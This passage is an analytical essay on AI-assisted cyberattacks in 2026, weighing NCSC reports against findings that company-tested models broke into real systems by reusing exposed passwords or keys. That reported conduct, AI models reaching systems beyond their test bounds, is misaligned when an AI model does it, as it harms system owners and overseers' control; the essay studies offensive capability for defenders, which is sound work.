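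The same pattern appeared in the AI companies' own tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. They did so even though they were far better at understanding code than the cheap models the NCSC described.

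For attacks like these, the cost of running an agent, the spread of ready-made attack software, and tests of how long a model keeps trying would probably give better warning than comprehension scores. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) focuses on similar factors, forecasting that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

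However, the NCSC's account can't show that attacks based on a deep understanding of code are rare, because it covers incidents that victims noticed and reported. An attacker who quietly used an unknown flaw would be much less likely to appear in it than one who used the new tools, which the officials say are noisy and easy to detect. The officials also warn that future tools may be stealthier.

The timing of the rise is not entirely clear either. In late September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, according to Martin, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Victims may have taken weeks to report incidents, or attackers may have used AI more often against old weaknesses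 while largely ignoring new ones. The second explanation would fit the NCSC's statement that nothing it saw was novel.

This may already be changing. On 1 December, a week after describing the attacks as familiar, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency was responding to news that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network. The cheap models behind the autumn's attacks may later gain similar abilities. If they do, attackers will have less need for forgotten keys and unpatched software, and tests of how well these models understand unfamiliar programs may give a more useful warning than they did in 2026.
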